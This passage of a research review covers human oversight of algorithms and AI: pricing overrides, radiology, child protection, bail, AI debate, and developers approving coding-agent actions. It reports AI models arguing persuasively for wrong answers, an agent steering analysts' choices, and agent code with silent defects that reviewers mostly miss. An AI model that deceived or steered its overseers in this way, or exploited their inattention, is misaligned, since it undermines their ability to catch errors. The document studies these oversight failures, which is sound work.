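That uncertainty is odd, because the worse-looking half should contain the same kind of override that had such a large effect when blocked in the first experiment. Huelden and colleagues attribute the weaker result to low statistical power, but low power can't explain a gap between 237% and an interval that stops at 30%. A likelier reason is that the managers' price cuts were only about half as deep the second time. The small starting profit in the first experiment must also explain some of the gap. In both experiments, the overrides that looked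 worse in advance turned out worse, but the size of a segment effect did not carry over, even within one company.

### X-rays on which the AI is unsure

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert, used only the image.

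For each possible finding, the radiologist gave a probability between 0 and 1 that it was present. The researchers compared this with the pooled verdict of five chest specialists, coded as 0 or 1. Without AI or clinical history, the average distance between the two was 0.226. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.008 either way, so any improvement in the average reading was at most 2%. There was no clear improvement even though the radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions.

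Radiologists' readings improved when the AI put the probability of a finding close to zero, and got worse when its prediction fell in the middle of the range. Wrong treatment decisions became less common in the first case and more common in the second. The average hides these opposite effects. There were too few cases with predictions above 80% to say much about them. Judged against the specialists' verdict, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so one would expect moving towards it to help most of them. It beat only 43% when the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants instead.

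This split is sound because the AI's prediction comes before the reading. The researchers also split the results by the radiologist's own confidence, and found that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident that nothing was wrong. Some of that pattern would probably appear even with a useless AI, because the researchers used the unaided reading both to sort the cases and as the baseline, and a second reading tends to be less extreme than an extreme first one. A radiologist who happened to give a healthy patient a 2% chance of disease will probably give a higher number next time, with or without AI.

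### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. It works with the odds that a finding is present:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common such a prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined the AI's evidence with their own correctly would give each a weight of 1 (*b* = *d* = 1). The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of *b* = 0.26, which is far too little, and their own a weight of *d* = 0.88. The researchers call this automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI's prediction is four times as common when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence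 are independent, the correct probability is 50%. A radiologist using the estimated weights would say about 30%.

Automation neglect alone can't explain why AI advice did harm. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts their assessment in the right direction but by too little, which loses some of the benefit of good advice. The harm comes from another mistake, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models and Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, though both come from the same image.

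For example, the findings were present in about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 40% seems worrying. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow has counted most of the evidence behind that prediction, and may even have reason to be less worried if the AI gives only 40%. When predictions fell between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Versions of the model that leave out this mistake fit the data much worse.

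The model also sorts the readings by what ignoring the overlap should do to them.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighting these changes by their shares gives +0.002, almost exactly the overall average. A large gain in a quarter of readings and smaller losses in the rest almost cancel out. The individual figures are probably too large, because the unaided reading again helps to sort the cases. The fitted model predicts changes of −0.018, +0.001 and +0.023.

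The researchers separately compared the radiologists with the AI alone. When the AI's prediction was close to zero, the AI alone did better than radiologists who saw its prediction, so oversight made things worse. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did best without seeing its prediction. A hospital that asks radiologists to judge the AI's uncertain cases may therefore get worse results if it shows them the AI's prediction first.

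### Complicated reports of child abuse

In the radiology experiment, people used an AI badly on the cases where its predictions were uncertain. In a child protection trial, by contrast, an algorithm helped people most on the complicated cases, even though it had less information about those cases than they did.

The trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) ran in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and chose about 30%. The algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of entering foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use the new allegation. The team could see the scores only for families chosen by lottery.

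The trial followed 4,681 children. Those whose team could see the scores had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.068). On an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six components in advance but not the index, so this is moderate evidence.

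The teams investigated no more families than before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, but they chose better. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the scores, which suggests that the teams missed fewer children in danger.

Almost all the benefit came from complex referrals, which Grimon and Mills identified in three ways. The effects below are changes in the harm index, measured in standard deviations.

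| Sign of a complex referral | Share of children | Effect without the sign | Effect with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's notes express uncertainty | 52% | +0.001 | −0.096 |
| Discussion lasts 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.008 | −0.106 |
| Relevant hospital visit in the previous 180 days | 16% | −0.001 | −0.315 |

The bottom row is the most trustworthy because the hospital visit happened before the lottery, while the notes and discussions came after it. The scores didn't change how often teams expressed uncertainty or talked for a long time, but they could have changed which referrals led them to do so. The bottom row also shows how much an average can dilute an effect, since a reduction of 0.315 in 16% of children is enough to produce the whole average reduction of 0.05.

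It is less clear that complexity was the reason. Without the scores, children with a recent hospital visit later suffered 0.55 standard deviations more harm than the others, so there was more harm to prevent. The teams also couldn't see hospital records, so an agency in their position could not use recent visits to identify the cases that benefit.

### What would the algorithm have done alone?

The trial compared teams that had the algorithm's scores with teams that didn't, and showed that the algorithm helped people. Grimon and Mills also claim that people improved on the algorithm. The law didn't allow the algorithm to decide alone, so they estimated the best results it could have achieved.

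They imagined a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, and applied it to the children whose teams had not seen the scores. This required a different treatment for each combination of decisions:

- If the team and the rule agreed, hospital records show what happened to the child.
- If the team investigated but the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without the investigation.
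- If the rule would have investigated but the team did not, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, stopping at the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits. They repeated this for a range of benefits.

These assumptions heavily favour the algorithm, because they treat the investigations it orders as protecting children and the ones it cancels as having no effect. Even so, children did slightly better under teams with scores than under the algorithm, provided that an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit is generous, since children placed in foster care differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation.

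But the difference was small enough to be chance. The trial gives fairly good evidence that teams did better with the algorithm than without it, but only suggestive evidence that they did better than the algorithm would have alone. The comparison assumed the best case for the algorithm, and its real results would probably have been worse, which makes the second claim more plausible. This reasoning fails if some investigations harm children, which is possible because investigations can be traumatic. Cancelling the harmful ones would have given the algorithm better results than its supposed best case.

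Grimon and Mills also asked whether teams should have followed the scores more closely. They looked at children with the top score of 20 whom teams did not investigate. Later harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score, but 0.1 above when it had. So requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 might have helped a lot before teams had the tool, but would have added little afterwards.

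The evidence on who gets investigated is firmer, because it doesn't depend on guesses about what an investigation achieves. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating Hispanic and low-income children at significantly higher rates than teams did without its scores. Teams with the scores kept those gaps smaller.

Still, this algorithm was a weak benchmark. Its designers built it to summarise a family's history, not to make decisions. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and the algorithm had no access to the allegation. Outperforming it is therefore little evidence of how people would compare with a system that could read the report.

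### Does private information explain the helpful cases?

The natural explanation for a helpful override is that the person has relevant information the AI lacks. Social workers know what the caller alleged, radiologists may know that the patient has had a cough for weeks, and a category manager may know that a style of boot is going out of fashion. It would also make sense for people to help most with unfamiliar cases, since the AI's data contain little about them.

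The radiology experiment supports this explanation most directly, because it randomised whether radiologists had the private information, in this case clinical history. Having the history made their readings more accurate. Among patients with similar AI predictions, radiologists also gave higher probabilities to those who had the finding than to those who did not, so they must have known something that the predictions left out. According to Agarwal and colleagues, an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have beaten 86% of radiologists, while the AI alone would have beaten 78%.

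However, the AI's predictions helped radiologists no more when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not see, than when they lacked it. The radiologists had useful information to add but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

At Zalando, overrides caused problems because they discarded information the algorithm had used. A manager may be right that a boot is going out of fashion and still lose money by cutting its price equally in every country, because the override replaces the separate prices the algorithm had set for each country. When the company blocked overrides, prices varied more between countries. A manager's private information therefore helps only if it is worth more than the information the override discards.

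Zalando's own forecasts could tell the better overrides from the worse ones. They should have struggled to do so if the good overrides had worked only because managers knew things the company's systems did not. Huelden and colleagues suggest another explanation. Zalando's pricing algorithm operates under safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, which managers can exceed. Some good overrides may have worked by releasing the algorithm from a limit that was costing money. Zalando could then get part of the benefit by loosening the limits, without involving managers, but the experiments did not test this.

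In child protection, private information can explain why the algorithm would have done poorly alone, but not why it helped the teams. They heard the allegation whether or not they saw a score, and they could already look up nearly all the records behind it. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support for this. With scores available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior" or "new". These are small changes in the use of words that the researchers chose themselves, so the idea needs a direct test. If it is right, the algorithm helped by giving teams more time to assess the allegation, which it could not do itself.

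## How much depends on who the overseer is?

Two people who review the same kind of case with the same AI can get very different results. The most detailed evidence comes from bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic US city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 judges there with the algorithm that advised them, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020.

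The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and recommended detention for the roughly 16% with the highest score for a new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes.

The judges' overrides did harm on average. Among the people they released, misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before trial) was 2.4 percentage points more common than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than a lottery. Angelova and colleagues kept these main findings in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

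### Working out what the algorithm would have done

A judge may override an algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she wants to release more or fewer people. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct rate among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did but used a different cutoff would match this benchmark.

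This measure assumes that judges have only one aim, to prevent misconduct. The law in this city allows no other, but a judge who quietly released a defendant because he had children at home would look unskilled. The comparison also holds the release rate fixed, so it ignores faults like requiring cash bail too often, which was the algorithm's main fault in Dane County. That helps explain why judges look worse here than they do there.

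The benchmark has a selective labels problem, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. The researchers got around this using the court's rota, which in effect assigned cases to judges at random within each shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants on average. If one judge released everybody with a low score, her records would show the misconduct rate for all low-score defendants, and the same rate should apply to the low-score defendants who came before other judges. This assumes that the assignment was as good as random. In support, the researchers found that defendants' recorded characteristics did not predict whether they got a lenient judge.

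No judge released everybody at every score, so the researchers' last step was to extrapolate. For each of nine score cutoffs, they took the defendants at or below the cutoff and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a straight line to the 62 points and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. For all defendants together, this was 14.7%. Joining the nine results gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate from about 70% upwards.

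The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge. The result depends heavily on having some estimate for the detained defendants. With no assumptions about them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, and then assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, the share stayed between 87% and 90%.

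The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm seems fairly secure, since the share was between 74% and 98% in every check, across different outcomes, methods and groups of defendants. The share who did worse than a lottery is much less certain, ranging from 14% for defendants charged with felonies to 92% when the outcome was a new arrest for violence.

The result is fragile because it depends on a small gap between two misconduct rates. Releasing defendants by lottery would produce the rate for all defendants, 14.7%, while the rate among those whom judges actually released was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the people in jail were safer than the people outside, and only about 9% of them would have missed court or been arrested again if released. That would be remarkable, but the 1.2-point gap is weak evidence for it because the 14.7% has a standard error (the typical size of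 the error due to chance) of 1 point.

### Why raw differences between people are too large

Some of the judges had only a few hundred cases or fewer, so luck had a large influence on their results. A list of raw results will always make people look more different than they are, because

observed variance = true variance + variance due to luck.

Empirical Bayes methods correct for this. They estimate the variance due to luck from the standard errors, subtract it to get the true variance, and then pull each person's result towards the group average:

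adjusted result = *w* × own result + (1 − *w*) × group average

*w* = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error of own result)

This is called shrinkage. Someone with thousands of cases has a small standard error and a *w* close to 1, so their result barely moves, while the result for someone with few cases moves close to the average.

For example, suppose that judges' true effects on misconduct average +2.4 points with a standard deviation of 2, and each judge's result has a standard error of 3. Then *w* is 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31. A judge who appears to beat the algorithm by 3 points gets an adjusted result of 0.31 × (−3) + 0.69 × 2.4, which is about +0.7. The best guess is that this judge is slightly worse than the algorithm, and she has about a one in three chance of being better.

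With these invented numbers, 88% of judges are truly worse than the algorithm, but only 75% look worse, because luck makes some of them appear better than it. The real figures are similar. In the raw data, 76% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the correction raised this to 90%. Angelova and colleagues used a method related to simple shrinkage that calculates each judge's probability of being worse and averages the probabilities.

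The correction also makes the 10% share of good judges uncertain. The standard error of that share is 6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 22%. The method also assumes that judges' true effects follow a bell curve, which always has a tail, so it will always count a few judges as better than the algorithm.

Splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half gives better evidence that skill is real. When one judge's earlier cases predicted 1 point more misconduct than another's, that judge's later cases had, on average, 0.69 points more. After allowing for noise, the correlation between predicted and later performance was 0.64. So some judges are consistently better than others, although this doesn't show that any of them beats the algorithm.

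### What set the better judges apart

To look for the causes, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into 19 with high skill and 43 with low skill. They used a generous definition of high skill, which included any judge whose probability of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so counting overrides would not have identified them. Years of experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree or a past career as a prosecutor would not have identified them either. Former police officers, however, were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. One such finding among eight characteristics could be luck, but the link was stronger when the researchers used the judges' actual results instead of the two groups. On that measure, cases decided by former officers had 2.5 points more misconduct than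 other judges' cases (standard error 0.7).

Both groups treated the information the algorithm used, such as age and past arrests, in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from that information alone. The two imitations performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. Misconduct was 1.7 points lower under the real high-skill judges than under their imitation, and 2.8 points higher under the real low-skill judges than under theirs. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and that the others mostly added noise when they tried to use it.

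That is probably right in direction but exaggerated in size. The researchers sorted the judges by their results, so the better group contains a disproportionate number of lucky judges, and an imitation copies a judge's habits but not their luck.

Low-skill judges also put more weight on an out-of-state address or a missing phone number, neither of which predicted misconduct well, and less on a violent charge, which was a better predictor. They reacted to irrelevant events too. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.064). In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the high-skill judges said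 they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to race and sex.

The better judges were also 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision for the people they released and 10 points less likely to set money bail. If supervision itself prevents misconduct, then some of their apparent skill in judging people comes from the conditions they chose, which a court could adopt without finding better judges.

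### Radiologists who gain and radiologists who lose

In radiology, the evidence on individuals concerns how much the AI helps each person, but it raises the same problem of telling people apart. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* summarises a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study by Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues. They used data on 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks from the experiment in which AI predictions made no clear difference on average.

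Rajpurkar's team again measured error as the distance from the five specialists' verdict, this time using the specialists' average estimate on a scale from 0 to 100. After shrinkage, the effect of the AI ranged from 1.3 points more error to 1.4 points less. These changes are modest compared with the radiologists' average errors without AI, which ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The changes were larger on some tasks, such as judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, where one radiologist's error rose by 8.9 points and another's fell by 5.6.

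The team then tried to predict who would benefit from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools. They fitted a model to half of the radiologists and used it to divide the other half into those likely to gain more and those likely to gain less, then swapped the halves. The group with the higher predicted gain improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09, so the model did not identify who would gain more. Someone who already knew the results could have formed two groups that differed by 0.83 points. Each group's figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so these traits may be weakly linked to the gain, but not strongly enough to be much use in choosing staff.

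When the team measured radiologists' skill on one set of X-rays and their improvement with AI on another, they found no significant link between the two. A simpler analysis shows weaker radiologists gaining more, but it uses the same unaided readings to rank their skill and as the baseline for improvement. Radiologists who had bad luck on those readings therefore look less skilled and then seem to improve with AI. The earlier split by radiologists' confidence has the same problem. Radiologists who were better without AI generally stayed better with it.

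Results differ on other tasks. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* reports an experiment in which people of low ability did gain more. Among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability accurately gained more. This is encouraging because an employer could test how accurately people judge their ability in advance by asking them to guess their own scores.

Occupation can matter too, at least when the groups compared are very different. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, when the AI's label was wrong, experienced tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and online participants 76%. The gap disappeared when the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant text. A difference between professionals and the public is also much easier to find than a difference between one radiologist and another.

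### Finding good overseers by their record

If background doesn't identify good overseers, organisations have to judge them on past performance, which takes years in a court. The average judge in the bail study released about 500 people in three and a half years. With misconduct at around 16%, it would take about 1,300 releases to distinguish a judge who beats the algorithm by 2 percentage points from one who only equals it. That is nearly nine years of work, even if the algorithm's own misconduct rate were known exactly. Angelova and colleagues accept that their results for single judges are generally too imprecise to show who is good.

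It is easier to show that some people are good overseers than to identify them. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a stock-ordering experiment in which the average person's gain over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, was mixed. The experiment still showed that some people gained in each of the three versions of the task. A manager can't do much with this result, except perhaps decide that keeping records is worthwhile.

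Where the right answers are known, an organisation can test people on prepared cases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that such a test must measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct work alone. If it measured only the first, someone who rejected everything would get full marks.

Whether people appear to over-rely on AI also depends on the answer key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) rescored 51 people's responses to AI advice on 27 medical images after independent radiologists had corrected the labels. Changing the labels on five images turned 101 apparent cases of over-reliance into justified agreement, and 51 cases of justified agreement into over-reliance. Responses that disagreed with the AI on those images also switched category, so the corrections reclassified nearly one in five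 responses without any change in people's behavior.

Recording people's behaviour can also change it. In the workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI alone was 85% accurate, and some workers were more accurate than that with its help. When workers' reliance on the AI was visible, a quarter of those who would otherwise have outperformed the AI alone did not.

An overseer's good record with one AI may not carry over to another. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice but could not discuss it. People differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Someone who accepts all the advice has no effect on the AI's accuracy, so they will score well with an accurate AI and badly with a worse one. A useful record therefore compares each person's results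 with those of the AI alone on the same cases.

Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models. Skill at working with the AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone (a correlation of 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone). People whose prompts took account of what the AI knew did better with it, but not significantly better alone. Employers may be able to test for or teach this skill. But the result may also just reflect good prompts, since the researchers scored the skill from the same prompts that produced the AI's answers. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because some people answered as few as three questions alone.

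### Can training make up the difference?

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to miss court or commit crimes, but they did not test this. In medicine, general training has not been enough to protect doctors from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which every doctor had taken a course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the course lasted 20 hours, and the 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Doctors given ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

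Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases, half of which came with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored significantly higher than doctors who saw the advice alone. Showing doctors which advice to check may be easier than teaching them to recognise bad advice themselves, but it helps only to the extent that the other models can detect the mistakes.

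## Do the same differences appear when people oversee language models and agents?

Unlike a bail algorithm or an X-ray model, which gives its overseer a number, a language model can generate arguments for its answer, and it may have far more knowledge of the subject than the person checking it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a system scalable oversight. One proposed solution is debate, in which two models generate arguments for opposite answers and a judge with less knowledge than either model picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an equally able model is used to find its flaws.

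Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. Researchers typically make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

### Debate with models as judges

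*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as stand-ins for human judges. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. The questions came from nine existing tests, with each question cut down to two possible answers. In three tests, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, the debaters and the judge had the same information.

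Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. For the text questions, the next table compares debate with a harder baseline, the judge answering without help.

| Judge | Debaters have a hidden article | Same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

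The gains in the middle column are less interesting because debaters who quote from an article give the judge facts it lacked, and every judge did even better when it read the article itself. Debate helped one of the four judges in the right-hand column, which is closer to the real problem of a judge who is less able than the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues also had Gemini argue for the answer it believed. In consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether its answer was right or wrong. In debate, they were slightly less accurate than in consultancy when Gemini was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Consultancy still had the higher average accuracy on the hidden-article questions, because Gemini answered 88% of them correctly. Someone choosing by average accuracy would therefore have picked the method in which judges caught fewer of the model's mistakes.

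### Human judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Each person answered before and after three rounds with either two debaters or a single adviser. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all of these roles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

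| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points, so the average describes each of them well. The gains highlighted in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for the others, compare debate with the single adviser, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from how the two groups did with the adviser. Even that difference may be due to chance, since a direct test of it gave *p* = 0.13.

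The single adviser's overall change of −1.4 points does hide two large, opposite effects. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. These figures combine the paper's results for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge. The effects nearly cancel because the researchers made the adviser wrong about half the time. No company would deploy an adviser that was wrong that often, so the −1.4 is a poor guide to the effect of a real one.

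If judges reacted the same way to an adviser that was right in a share *q* of cases, their accuracy would be

84% × *q* + 37% × (1 − *q*).

This reaches 70%, the same as debate, when *q* is about 0.7. With a better adviser, consultancy would give more accurate judgements than debate, but the judge would do worse than someone who accepted everything the adviser said. Oversight would then lower accuracy on average, even though the judge would still correct more than a third of the adviser's mistakes. Real judges would probably learn to trust a reliable adviser more. A reliable adviser's mistakes may also be harder to spot, and Kenton and colleagues found that their judges were fooled more often by wrong answers the model had chosen than by wrong answers it had been given.

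Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with models as judges. When GPT-4o judged debates, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it a persona with a participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters about that persona.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Most evidence on how people supervise agents, AI systems that take actions such as running commands, comes from records of ordinary use. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

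Rejections fell by more than half in five months. Users may have stopped reading the requests, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, and the approval rate would rise either way. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous request and a user who catches none will have approval rates 0.1 percentage points apart, provided they treat all other requests alike. The rate also leaves out requests that users have switched off, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks disabled.

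Approval rates also depend on the kind of request. Users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. If one request in ten were a plan, the combined approval rate would be 93.4%. If one in fifty were, it would be 96.3%, even though users were just as careful. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, who oversaw agents in at least four ways: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Counting approved commands misses most of this oversight.

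Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks the records down by user experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. By this measure, experienced users oversee less, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

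That seems plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. And the approval data cover only people who joined after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February study was averaging about five a day and was probably unusual from the start.

The overall interruption rate depends on the mix of new and experienced users. If each group accounted for half of the turns, the rate would be 7%. If new users' share rose to three quarters, the rate would fall to 6%, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that people were becoming complacent. This is a realistic concern because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

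Human involvement also varied with task complexity. Among actions that other companies' software carried out through Anthropic's models, some human involvement was visible in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude did the classifying and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic rated the risk of these actions but took its interruption rates from Claude Code, so the study gives no interruption rate by risk. Anthropic warns that the study's reassuring averages, such as 0.8% of actions being irreversible, can hide risky uses.

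Definitions matter at least as much as the mix. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code they left to it. When pushback is counted along with interruptions, the figure is 50.2% of prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's own data, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

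None of these records shows whether stepping in improved the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents with a person in the loop outperformed fully autonomous ones. It does not break this finding down by task or user.

### Planting the mistakes

An organisation can test whether reviewers approve requests out of inattention or justified trust by including some requests it knows are wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing this and blocking the wrong actions before they can cause damage. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

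Anthropic had a research vendor run a test on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

Even the early figure is poor, so the average is not hiding a group of sessions in which reviewers did well. The decline is less certain. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random, and people who get through 50 requests may be the ones who click fastest. It also does not break the results down by the testers' experience or by type of command. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic published the result while announcing an automated replacement for these requests, which gave it a reason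 to emphasise how badly people do.

Many decisions have no right answer, so researchers can't test oversight of them by planting a mistake. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin instead used a coin flip to decide which of two defensible options an agent would favour. Fifty professional analysts worked with the agent on a policy question. On four choices about how to do the analysis, they chose the option it favoured 86% of the time. Because the coin flip determined which option that was, agreement that high can't be explained by the analysts and the agent reaching the same view independently.

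The agent's influence on the final recommendation was much less clear. When the agent favoured an option at that step, the share of analysts who chose it rose by 17 points (*p* = 0.069), compared with 72 points for the analytical choices. However, the sides the agent had taken on the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, so the agent may have had most of its influence before the analysts reached the last step. The analysts deferred to the agent, but because both options were defensible, the trial doesn't show whether deferring made their work worse.

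### Code that looks right

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests missed. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. They could not submit code that failed the tests, so the design made visible defects hard to miss.

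Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people. Frequent users of agents were no better at fixing the defects than people who rarely used agents, which is a reason not to treat Anthropic's interruption figures as proof that experience makes better overseers.

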